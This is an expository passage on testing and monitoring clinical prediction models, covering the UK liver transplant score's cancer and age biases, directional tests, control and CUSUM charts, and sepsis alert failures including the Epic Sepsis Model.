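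By November 2021, NHS Blood and Transplant had results from the unit's computer simulation of the scheme's first full financial year, which covered 559 donors and 1,194 patient registrations. Patients with cancer made up 21% of the list but ranked first for only 5% of donors under the scoring then in use. They actually received 12% of the livers, because surgeons may decline an offer for the patient ranked first. NHS Blood and Transplant concluded that this version of the scoring gave patients with cancer too little priority.

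The unit also found a weakness in the waiting-list baselines. M1 included the year in which a patient joined the list, and the software treated everyone who joined after 2012 as if they had joined in the earliest year of the data. That was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it, when the cancer data contained only 153 registrations. The baseline varied greatly with the year chosen. When the unit changed only the cancer baseline year, from 2009 to 2011, the number of times a cancer patient came top rose from 26 to 104. After an update that added patients registered up to 2016 but kept the earliest years as the baseline, the number fell to 15.

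The registry also had few deaths beyond two years on the list. By then most patients had received a transplant, died or left the list for another reason, yet M1 had to predict survival over five years of waiting. The unit therefore recommended replacing the registry baselines with curves built from published survival figures. For cancer, these came from patients who had seemed suitable for a transplant but never received one. In the simulation, the recommended version ranked cancer patients first for 15% of donors.

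The operator's 2021 papers thus describe the problem as too few offers and unstable baselines. Attia and colleagues described it in terms that any doctor could check against medical knowledge. But their letter did not prompt the correction. The new estimates went live on 4 October 2022, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, three months before *The Lancet* accepted the letter. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the letter, had served on the working unit.

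The correction came four and a half years after the launch. Narayanan and colleagues report that the score rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer during roughly the first three years. In September 2019, an untested software change to the same scheme altered the number of patients who appeared as named candidates, and the operator removed it after eight days. The cancer fault had been present since the launch, so there was no earlier period of normal offers under the score to compare it with, as there was for the software change.

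### The dispute over the score

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, published in *The Lancet* in July 2023. According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Prasad's group pointed out that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. They also argued that young patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. One of the defenders, Varuna Aluvihare, had sat on the working unit with Rowe.

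Allen and colleagues found that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that survival after a transplant did not worsen. But they compared outcomes before and after the launch, and the scheme also replaced regional with national offering at that time, which might explain some of the improvement. The improvement has not held in every year. In the operator's ninety-month review, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% after the launch, compared with 10% to 11% before it.

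Even a lasting fall in deaths would not show that the score treats cancer correctly, because a fault can move livers from one group of patients to another and leave the totals almost unchanged, or even slightly better. In the 2021 simulation, 49 patients died or became too ill under the faulty version and 48 under the recommended one, while the faulty version gave about 5% more patient-years (4,086 against 3,886).

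A directional test runs the whole waiting-list calculation twice, so its result is much harder to dismiss on the grounds that one parameter means little in isolation. That objection has some force against criticism of a single coefficient.

The argument about stable livers is harder to dismiss, because patients with cancer have healthier livers on average. In the data behind the original model, their median bilirubin was 21, compared with 57 for patients without cancer. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* concludes that patients without the cancer were likely to gain more survival from a transplant because their livers worked less well. A sound score might therefore offer cancer patients fewer livers than their share of the list. But this difference between groups gives no reason to expect the same person, with the same blood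 results, to live longer after developing a tumour.

Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023) replied in the same issue, in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. Narayanan and colleagues draw a broader criticism from the letters about the score, which is that M2, the expected survival with a new liver, hardly affects the ranking. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so M2 is about four and a half years out of five for nearly everyone. The differences between patients come mostly from M1, so the score mainly measures need, although the UK adopted it to measure benefit.

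Public information is less clear on whether the 2022 correction has worked. In a joint statement in April 2025, seven patient organisations were still asking for an update on whether it had had its intended effect (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025).

### Why older patients score higher

The score also favours older patients, for a different reason. In 2024 researchers took the ages and blood results of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, added representative synthetic data and modelled the scores. The older and younger groups were equally ill by the usual UK measure of severity, but their median predictions differed greatly:

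| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients could reach a score that made an offer likely while still too well to qualify for the list, whereas many younger patients had to be severely ill to reach that score.

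The five-year limit largely explains this. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 3 of the next 5 years without a transplant and 4.4 with one, while a 65-year-old would live for 1 year without and 4.4 with. Their scores are 1.4 and 3.4 years, so the older patient gets the liver. But if the transplant would let the younger patient live for 35 years and the older one for 15, the gains over their whole lives are 32 and 14 years, and the younger patient would rank first.

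The software correctly calculates what its designers asked for, which was survival within five years. They chose that limit because longer follow-up was not readily available. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people. The size of the gap in survival without a transplant is less certain because the 2024 researchers cautioned that biases in waiting-list data might make the predictions less accurate.

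The two problems also interact. Patients with liver cancer are older on average, so correcting the cancer fault gave more livers to older patients. In the simulation of the recommended version, patients in their sixties received 43% of the livers, compared with 37% in reality.

The correct result of a directional test on age depends on the goal, so the goal has to be decided first. A score that rises with age may be right if the goal is to gain life over five years, but it is probably wrong if the goal is to gain life overall.

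NHS Blood and Transplant has since reviewed the scheme. PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, described a September 2025 draft in its response, *NLOS*. The draft recommended a score based on need, including quality of life, advised against using age as an unadjusted variable, and proposed an appeals process and a calculator that people could use to work out scores themselves. The charity complained that adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation, so the new scheme was not yet in effect at the start of 2026.

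### How to run a directional test

The liver case suggests a general method. A team chooses a patient characteristic, writes down which way the prediction should move when it changes, changes it for every patient in a simulated population, and counts how often the prediction moves the wrong way.

Clinicians should state the expected direction and their reason for it before anyone runs the test, because it is easy to invent an explanation afterward for whatever the model does. For the sepsis model at Ruth's hospital, a doctor might write that a higher lactate, all else equal, should never lower the score.

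Some facts in a patient's record can't be changed on their own. Adding cancer to a patient in the liver scheme also requires a tumour size, and adding diabetes to someone with normal blood sugar and no medication may create a patient unlike almost any real one. A model's prediction for such a patient is weak evidence of how it performs on real ones. One solution is to start from real records and copy the missing details from similar patients who have the disease.

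A fault may affect only some patients, so the population matters. The table applies the invented baselines of 0.80 and 0.90 to four patients whose multipliers differ between the two models.

| Patient | Multiplier without cancer | Multiplier with cancer | Survival without cancer | Survival with cancer | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.81 | Wrong |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | Wrong |
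| C | 2 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.59 | Right |
| D | 3 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.66 | Wrong |

Three of the four violate the expected direction. A tester who tried only patient C would have passed the model.

A count of predictions that move in the wrong direction should take the size of each change into account. A model made of many decision trees may lower a risk from 12.1% to 12.0% when it should have raised it, but this would not change the patient's treatment. It is more useful to report how many patients' predicted risks move the wrong way by more than a set amount, and how many cross a threshold at which doctors act.

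This kind of test requires only a way to score made-up patients. It doesn't require outcomes or access to the model's inner workings, so a team can run it before the model scores any real patients. Ewen Harrison, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, and his team built a web calculator for the liver score. Narayanan and colleagues describe how Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, used it to see how the score treated her age.

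A directional test can also find faults in how health record codes are mapped to a calculator's inputs, if the tester makes the change in the record rather than in the calculator. In the QRISK2 case, if the mapping had lost the code for rheumatoid arthritis, adding that code to a test patient's record would have left the score unchanged. A tester who typed the disease directly into the calculator would have missed the fault.

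The test's main weakness is that it covers only the directions somebody thought to write down. It also passes a model whose predictions move in the right direction by the wrong amount. For example, a model that raises a risk by 1% for smokers passes even if smoking should double that risk.

### Building the direction into the model

Developers can instead build the direction into a model with a monotonic constraint, which guarantees that the prediction never falls when a chosen input rises and the other inputs stay the same. In a regression, the developer keeps the coefficient at or above zero. In a model made of decision trees, the software rejects any split that would give patients with higher values a lower prediction, and it prevents later splits from reversing that order.

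A monotonic constraint concerns how the score changes with an input, and a model can satisfy it while predicting badly. The FDA's separate requirement that sepsis scores be monotonic concerns how the actual risk changes with the score.

Constraints on the direction of a model's predictions work well where the medicine is simple, but many inputs are dangerous when they are either too high or too low. In sepsis, both a very low temperature and a high one are bad signs. A constraint that only let predicted risk rise with temperature would make the model worse for cold patients.

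Constraints would not have prevented the cancer fault either. Even if the developer had made survival in the cancer model fall with tumour size, tumour number and every abnormal blood test, adding cancer would still have switched the patient to a model with better baseline survival. The developer would have had to combine the two models into one with cancer as an input, or someone would have had to test how predictions changed when a patient moved from one model to the other.

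### Directional tests within a wider audit

In *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues proposed a way for teams to decide which directions are worth testing. Auditors begin with the clinical task, list the errors the system could make, trace the components that might cause each one and consider how it would affect patients. They then test for those errors by reviewing cases the model got wrong, comparing subgroups of patients and deliberately altering inputs. Liu and colleagues want developers and the hospitals that use a model to share responsibility for the audit.

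For the liver score, an auditor tracing components would have found early on that cancer and non-cancer patients had separate models. The obvious next step is to test what happens when a patient moves from one model to the other, and the score would have failed that test. Comparing subgroups would also have helped, since cancer patients' share of top places was far below their share of the list. The audit is not a proven remedy, though, and a team without enough medical knowledge may never list the error that matters.

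### When the wrong direction is real

A failed test shows that a prediction conflicts with medical expectation, but not why. For example, a pneumonia model linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because intensive care had lowered the death rate among patients with asthma.

In the 1990s, a team trained a neural network that was more accurate than a simple regression, but chose not to use it on patients. A separate, readable model trained on the same data had revealed the asthma pattern, and the team feared that the network had learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Their new model gave each input its own graph, which doctors could inspect and correct. It showed the asthma effect again and also linked a history of heart disease to lower risk, probably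 for the same reason.

Reading the model was enough to find the asthma problem because asthma had its own term, whereas the liver score had no term for cancer. A directional test would have flagged both problems, but they need different repairs.

One way to tell whether an odd direction comes from an unstable estimate or a consistent pattern in the data is to refit the model with another reasonable modelling choice. Changing the baseline year for the liver score quadrupled the number of times cancer patients ranked first, which points to an unstable estimate. The asthma pattern would persist after refitting on similar data because hospitals kept treating these patients sooner. More data from the same hospitals would only have made the misleading estimate more precise. A monotonic constraint would at best have reduced the effect of asthma to zero, even though the risk without intensive care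 is higher than average, and it would have hidden the evidence that something was wrong.

The next step is to find out what care the patients received. If those with the surprising characteristic got earlier or stronger treatment, the prediction may be accurate only for patients who will get the same care. Waiting-list data have a similar problem. Centres tended to transplant the sickest patients, so the registry doesn't show how many of them would have died without a transplant. To avoid overly optimistic predictions, the developers of M1 gave extra statistical weight to comparable patients who stayed on the list, but this made the estimates less certain.

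The medical expectation is occasionally wrong. Doctors long avoided giving beta-blockers to patients with heart failure because these drugs weaken the heartbeat, until randomised trials in the 1990s showed that they reduced deaths. A directional test written before those trials would have marked a correct prediction as a violation. A surprising direction is worth treating as a possible discovery if it appears in data from several hospitals and differences in treatment or patient selection can't explain it. Even then, doctors usually need evidence from a trial before they should act on it.

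## Monitoring scores and alerts before outcomes are known

A model that passes every test before launch can go wrong later, for example when a laboratory changes the code for a blood test. A hospital can look for these faults by tracking the model's inputs and outputs daily. The checks don't require knowing which patients developed the predicted condition, such as sepsis, so the results can be ready the same evening.

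The simplest figure to track is the alert rate, which is 6% if a sepsis model triggers alerts for 30 of the 500 patients a hospital scores in a day. The hospital can also track the distribution of all the scores, the share of patients missing each input and the usual values of each input. These figures help staff find the cause of a change. If white cell counts stop reaching the model, the alert rate may fall only slightly, but the share of patients without a white cell count rises to 100%.

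### Control charts for the alert rate

The alert rate varies by chance even when nothing is wrong. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots the rate over time with limits that chance alone should rarely cross. The usual limits for a proportion lie three standard deviations either side of the average:

limits = p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

Here p̄ is the usual alert rate and n is the number of patients scored that day. With a rate of 6% and 500 patients, one standard deviation is 1.06 percentage points, so the limits are about 2.8% and 9.2%. The chart signals on any day with at least 46 alerts or at most 14.

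If a software update doubled the alert rate to 12%, the chart would have about a 98% chance of signalling on the first day. If nothing changed, it would give a false alarm roughly once a year. But a rise to 7% would add only five alerts a day, about as much as the daily number varies by chance, so the chart would take around four weeks, on average, to signal it.

The formula assumes that days differ only by chance, but admissions also differ between weekdays and weekends and between summer and winter. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting each observation from such known patterns and charting the difference between the predicted and observed values.

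### CUSUM charts for small changes

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from successive days. For each day t, the team first converts the alert rate p_t into standard deviations above the usual rate, z_t = (p_t − p̄) / σ. It then updates a running total:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The allowance k is usually half the change the team wants to detect. A rise from 6% to 7% is 0.94 standard deviations, so k is 0.47. On an ordinary day z_t is near zero, so subtracting k lowers the total towards zero. The chart signals when the total exceeds a limit h, here 5.

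Suppose the rate rises to about 7% and the first three days bring 36, 31 and 38 alerts, all well below the control chart's limit of 46. The first day is 1.13 standard deviations above average, so the total is 1.13 − 0.47 = 0.66. It falls to 0.38 on the second day and rises to 1.4 on the third. With a true rate of 7%, the total passes 5 after about 11 days on average.

Lowering h to 4 would cut the delay to about 9 days but raise false alarms from less than one a year to more than one. The version above detects only rises, so the hospital needs a second running total to detect falls.

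CUSUM charts are already used in British healthcare. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* describes a version that compares a general practice's prescribing with that of all other practices. The alert threshold is a multiple of each measure's usual variation, so that noisy measures don't trigger constant alerts. Comparing hospitals with their peers would also suit prediction models, because a change that affects every hospital, such as a flu season, would mostly cancel out. The method found changes that its developers considered clinically important, but they had not formally assessed how useful the alerts were.

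### Changes in scores and inputs

An alert rate reduces each score to a yes or no. The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check credit scores, measures how far the whole distribution has moved. The team sorts scores into bands and compares each band's current share of patients (a) with its usual share (e):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Each term is zero if the band's share is unchanged and positive if it has risen or fallen. The table shows an invented week in which the alert rate doubles, with alerts starting at a score of 25.

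| Score | Usual share | Share this week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 70% | 60% | 0.015 |
| 10–24 | 24% | 28% | 0.006 |
| 25 or more | 6% | 12% | 0.042 |

The total is 0.063. Under the common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means a stable distribution and one above 0.25 means a major change, so a hospital that relied on this rule would ignore a doubling of its alerts. With few patients, the rule can instead suggest a shift that hasn't happened. If a ward scores 50 patients a day and uses ten bands, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.18. The PSI is more useful as a supplement to the alert rate, for instance to detect scores bunching well below the alert threshold.

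The same tools work for inputs. A proportion chart can track how often lactate is missing, and a chart of daily averages can show recorded weights more than doubling when a new scale sends pounds instead of kilograms. Feng and colleagues recommend Hotelling's T² when the relationship between inputs matters. It applies the squared distance used to recognise unusual patients to a group's averages. It could detect that upper and lower blood pressure readings no longer rise together, even if neither average looks odd.

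As with plausibility rules, false alarms add up across inputs. Separate three-sigma charts for all 66 of the sepsis model's inputs would produce a false alarm about every six days, so Feng and colleagues advise focusing mainly on the inputs that most affect the predictions.

### The surge in sepsis alerts in 2020

The best-documented jump in a prediction model's alert rate came at the start of the Covid pandemic. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected scores from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first Covid case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

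| Week, counted from the first Covid case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The University of Michigan, one of the four systems, paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid admission, because nurses had reported that there were too many.

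Part of the rise in the alert rate came from emptier wards. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the fall in patient numbers alone would have raised the alert rate from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise came from an increase in alerts. There were 43% more three weeks after the first case than three weeks before it.

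A control chart could have given an earlier warning than the nurses did. The formula gives an upper limit of about 10% for the pooled figures, and the alert rate passed that limit one week after the first case. The hospitals were still producing slightly fewer alerts than usual then, so nobody would have felt overloaded. A single hospital's figures are noisier, so a chart there might have taken longer to give a warning.

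Michigan could not have determined from the chart whether the alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and many of the patients were seriously ill. They point out that even accurate alerts may have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections. The surge is good evidence that alert rates can change quickly, but it is only weak evidence that the model was faulty.

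### A slow rise at a German hospital

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues (2024) reported no surge in alerts during the pandemic, although surges occurred elsewhere. They built models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals, trained them on older records and ran them on later ones, up to 2021, to imitate years of use.

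At the heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen, the sepsis model's alert rate stayed between 12.5% and 12.8% from 2019 to 2021. At the community hospital in Nürtingen, it rose every year, from 11.9% in 2018 to 13.1% in 2019, 14.7% in 2020 and 17.2% in 2021. Sepsis was no more common there in 2021 than in 2018, so most of the extra alerts were false. The other two models at Nürtingen also triggered more alerts over time.

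The rise began before the pandemic. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it probably happened because patients' records came to include more observations, which gave the models more chances to detect warning signs. AUROC did not change significantly at either hospital, though calibration shifted for some models. A team that tracked only AUROC would have missed that the number of patients with a sepsis alert rose by almost half.

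These results are compatible with the American ones. The German study reports alert rates by year, which can hide a surge lasting a few weeks. If a rate of 13% doubled for four weeks, the average for the year would rise by only one percentage point. The models were also different, and no doctor was receiving their alerts. A CUSUM chart could detect a slow rise like Nürtingen's within weeks, while a control chart that kept resetting its average to recent data might never signal it.

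### How simpler alerts break

Hospitals have used alerts that follow written rules, such as reminders to order a test, for much longer than prediction models. Both depend on the same records and codes, so faults in the alerts can suggest what might go wrong with the models. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four such faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

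| Alert | Cause of the fault | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | Over 3 years | 9,774 missing alerts |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions on sex and smoking but left them blank, so no child could meet them | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts |
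| All reminders | A software upgrade caused reminders to appear for the wrong patients | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | After a server restart, another system reported that no drugs belonged to this class | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

The number of patients affected was smaller because one patient can trigger the same alert many times. The team estimated the missing and extra alerts by predicting each day's alert count from the date and whether it fell on a weekend, then comparing the prediction with the logged count.

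Staff reported the extra alerts almost at once. After the upgrade, for example, a healthy two-month-old boy's record showed alerts recommending a mammogram and a Pap smear. Nobody reported the missing alerts, and one of the researchers discovered the amiodarone fault by luck when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. The team then graphed all 201 active alerts and noticed that the lead reminder had stopped in 2009 and come back in 2011.

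The amiodarone alert's failure would have been hard to catch with a control chart. The alert applied only to patients who had taken the drug for at least a year, so the number of alerts didn't change for the first year after the drug's code changed. It then fell gradually, because patients who had started the drug earlier still had the old code. A chart of the rule's input would have worked far better, since new prescriptions under the old code, 40, would have dropped to zero immediately.

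An analyst at another hospital found a fault this way after prescriptions for one brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine suddenly dipped. Doctors had switched to a new brand, but the alert that reminded them to check blood levels of the drug did not include the new brand's code, so they no longer got the reminder for patients taking it.

That case comes from *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), which analysed 68 faults at 14 US sites. The most common causes were mistakes in building the rule (14 cases) and in designing it (11), followed by new codes and software defects (10 each). Users reported 37 of the faults, and reviews of alert logs found 17. Alerts appeared when they shouldn't have in 33 cases and failed to appear in 18. Most of the cases came from interviews and surveys of staff, who could only describe faults they knew about, so missing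 alerts are probably more common than these figures suggest.

Automatic monitoring caught one complete failure. A hospital relied on an outside service for alerts about whether a scan was appropriate, and a connection fault blocked them for four days. No doctor complained. The hospital found out because its monitoring system detected that the alerts had dropped from over 1,000 a day to none.

Such faults seem to be widespread. In the 2016 study's survey of 29 hospital information chiefs, 27 said their organisation had experienced at least one, and 24 said users had reported some. Only six had found any by reviewing reports on how their alerts performed. The survey went to a professional mailing list, so its respondents may not be typical.

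### Tests of anomaly detection on alert logs

Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, tested control charts on five years of logs from Oregon Health and Science University. First, a doctor reviewed graphs of 226 rule-based alerts and picked out 21 that looked odd. The team then checked each alert's edit history and asked the staff responsible about it. Four were real faults, eight had harmless explanations and nine remained unexplained.

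Neither analysts nor users had noticed any of the four faults before. One affected a reminder to give flu vaccinations before discharge. Staff had to switch the reminder on by hand every autumn, and in two separate years it stayed off because the person who normally did this was on leave.

Control charts worked for only 154 of the 226 alerts, because the others had no stable period to serve as a baseline. On those 154, the charts flagged 18 (95%) of the 19 alerts the doctor had considered odd. They also flagged 44 the doctor had considered normal, so 29% of the flagged alerts were ones the doctor had considered odd.

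These percentages measure agreement with a person looking at a graph, which is easier to achieve than finding faults. Of the 62 alerts the charts flagged, only three (about 5%) were confirmed faults. Schifman and colleagues found a similar share of real problems among laboratory delta checks. The true figure for the charts could be higher, since some of the nine unexplained alerts may also have been faults.

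The long delay made the investigation harder because staff were trying to explain changes from up to five years earlier, and the record system had overwritten old versions of the rules. Kassakian and colleagues expect anomalies to be much easier to explain if hospitals investigate them as they happen.

More complicated statistics may help with some faults. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, tried six methods on four alerts with known faults. Five of the methods detected the faults in a lead-testing alert and a vaccination alert, and the sixth detected the fault in the amiodarone alert. This suggests that a hospital needs more than one method, but four known faults are too few to show how well any method would work in daily use.

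### Detecting shifts in patients without outcomes

Machine-learning researchers call outcomes "labels", so they call monitoring without outcomes label-free or label-agnostic. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tested one such method on ten years of records from more than 143,000 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals (*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, 2025).

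The method compares the model's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones. This avoids a separate test for every input. To measure the difference, it uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a formula for how similar two outputs are:

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

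If the outputs haven't changed, a new patient's output resembles the old outputs as much as it resembles the other new ones, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. The MMD rises as the new outputs become less similar to the old ones.

The researchers detected shifts between types of hospital, age groups and sources of admission, such as nursing homes. They also detected shifts during the pandemic and after laboratories introduced a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. Some of the shifts worsened the models' performance. A model trained at teaching hospitals did worse at community hospitals, and changes in how often doctors ordered certain blood tests reduced accuracy for some groups, including patients with lung disease.

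They also used detected shifts as a trigger for retraining the model, which worked better than leaving it unchanged. The best results came from updating every 120 days with data from the latest 60 days. But these were simulations on past records from one region, where every shift had a medical or administrative cause that the researchers could look up. Automatic retraining could be harmful if the shift comes from a fault, such as a failed laboratory feed, because the model would adapt to the damaged data and the warning would disappear.

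### Harmless drift

A change in the data often leaves a model as accurate as before. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, 13.6% of the sepsis predictions made in the first two hours of a hospital stay reached the alert threshold, compared with about 2% to 3% later on. If the share of these early predictions rose from 10% to 30%, perhaps because more patients went home quickly, the overall alert rate would rise from about 3.4% to 5.7%. A control chart would flag the increase, even though the model would score each patient as before. Charting early and later predictions separately would avoid this false alarm.

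A hospital can narrow down the cause of a signal by keeping the records of a fixed set of past patients and rescoring them. If the scores have changed, something in the software has changed. Otherwise, the cause lies in the new patients or in the data that reach the model, and the hospital can check the input charts next.

Feng and colleagues warn against relying too much on the importance of each input to a model when judging whether drift matters. If respiratory rate becomes more important to a model's predictions, this shows only that patients' respiratory rates have changed. Respiratory rate may even have become a worse predictor of illness.

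Past data are a better test because the outcomes are already known. A team can check whether earlier shifts in the inputs coincided with falls in accuracy and set its limits accordingly. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* takes this approach with models that predict deaths in MIMIC-IV, a large research database of hospital records.

### Faults present from the first day

All these charts compare the present with the past, so they can't reveal a fault that has always been there. Of the 68 faults that Wright and colleagues collected, 37 were present from the day the alert went live. Fourteen of the 68, including some of those 37, left the alert rate unchanged because the alert appeared for the right patients but displayed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action.

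*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving how patients take a drug. For example, a rule meant for drugs that circulate through the body may also include drugs that act only where the patient applies them. If the rule included them from the start, the extra alerts would be part of the baseline and the chart would look steady and normal.

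Finding such faults requires comparing the model with something other than its own history. Before launch, a hospital can use a validation study to estimate the alert rate, then investigate if the rate in the first week is far from that estimate. It can also compare inputs with independent records. In the QRISK2 case, TPP could have compared the number of patients the calculator counted as having rheumatoid arthritis with the number that practices had diagnosed. Comparing practices with each other would have been much less useful, because the affected practices all used the same mapping.

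## Comparing predictions with what happened to patients

Comparing a model's predictions with what later happened to patients can reveal faults present from launch and errors that look medically believable. But the hospital has to wait for the outcomes, and doctors who act on a prediction may change the outcome that would have tested it.

### How outcome monitoring works

The hospital stores every score when the software calculates it, along with the time and the model version. Rescoring patients later from a cleaned database is a poor substitute because the inputs may have changed. Once the outcomes are known, the team links them to the stored scores and calculates calibration, AUROC and the ratio of observed to expected events. Guan and colleagues describe a simple alarm rule, in which the team investigates if a performance measure falls more than a set margin below its value in the original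 validation.

The team should also calculate these figures for separate groups of patients, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the overall figures. In this invented example, the model predicts the total number of deaths exactly.

| Group | Patients | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 600 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 65 and over | 400 | 70 | 80 | 1.14 |
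| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

The result also depends on which scores the team counts. Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan's hospital. When they counted each stay once, the AUROC was 0.82 and 13% of the flagged patients developed sepsis. When they counted every score and checked whether sepsis began within four hours, the AUROC was 0.75 and only 2% of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis in that time. The per-stay figures suit a hospital that uses the model to draw up a watch list, but a hospital that pages a doctor at every alert needs the per-score figures.

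A model's measured performance depends just as much on how the outcome is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* compared one set of scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. If a hospital changed its definition between two reports, the model could seem to get worse even though it hadn't changed.

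### How long an error takes to show

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for 200 patients a month, and the true rate becomes 13%. The hospital expects 20 deaths a month and sees 26 on average. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the team pools the months since the change and divides the excess deaths by their standard deviation. After m months,

z = (26m − 20m) / √(200m × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 1.4 × √m

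On average, the z-score is 2.8 after four months and 3.2 after five, when it passes the limit of 3 used on control charts. By then, an average of 30 more patients have died than the model predicted. Random variation could delay the signal, so the hospital would need about ten months of data to have a 90% chance of seeing it. The calculation also assumes that the team starts pooling data when the error starts. Including earlier, accurate months would dilute the excess, a problem that a CUSUM chart of deaths largely avoids.

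The wait for each outcome adds to this time. If the model predicts death within 30 days, the hospital has the fifth month's results at the end of the sixth. If it predicts death within a year, the signal comes after about 17 months. Feng and colleagues suggest shortening the wait by tracking an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival, but this can miss an error that affects only later deaths.

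### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Ötles and colleagues compared the model's scores with outcomes for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%.

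The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Most of the sepsis patients it flagged had already received timely antibiotics. Only 183 had not, or about one in every 38 patients flagged.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

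Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings, saying the researchers had picked a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before launch. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alerts but missed more cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on it.

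Version 2 followed in August 2022 and uses an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), Epic began work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results came out, so the study was at most one reason for the change.

Later evaluations of the first version reported AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to Tuttle and colleagues. The lowest figure also came from Michigan. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) analysed 77,582 stays there and showed how much the result depended on the timing of the scores.

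| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% |

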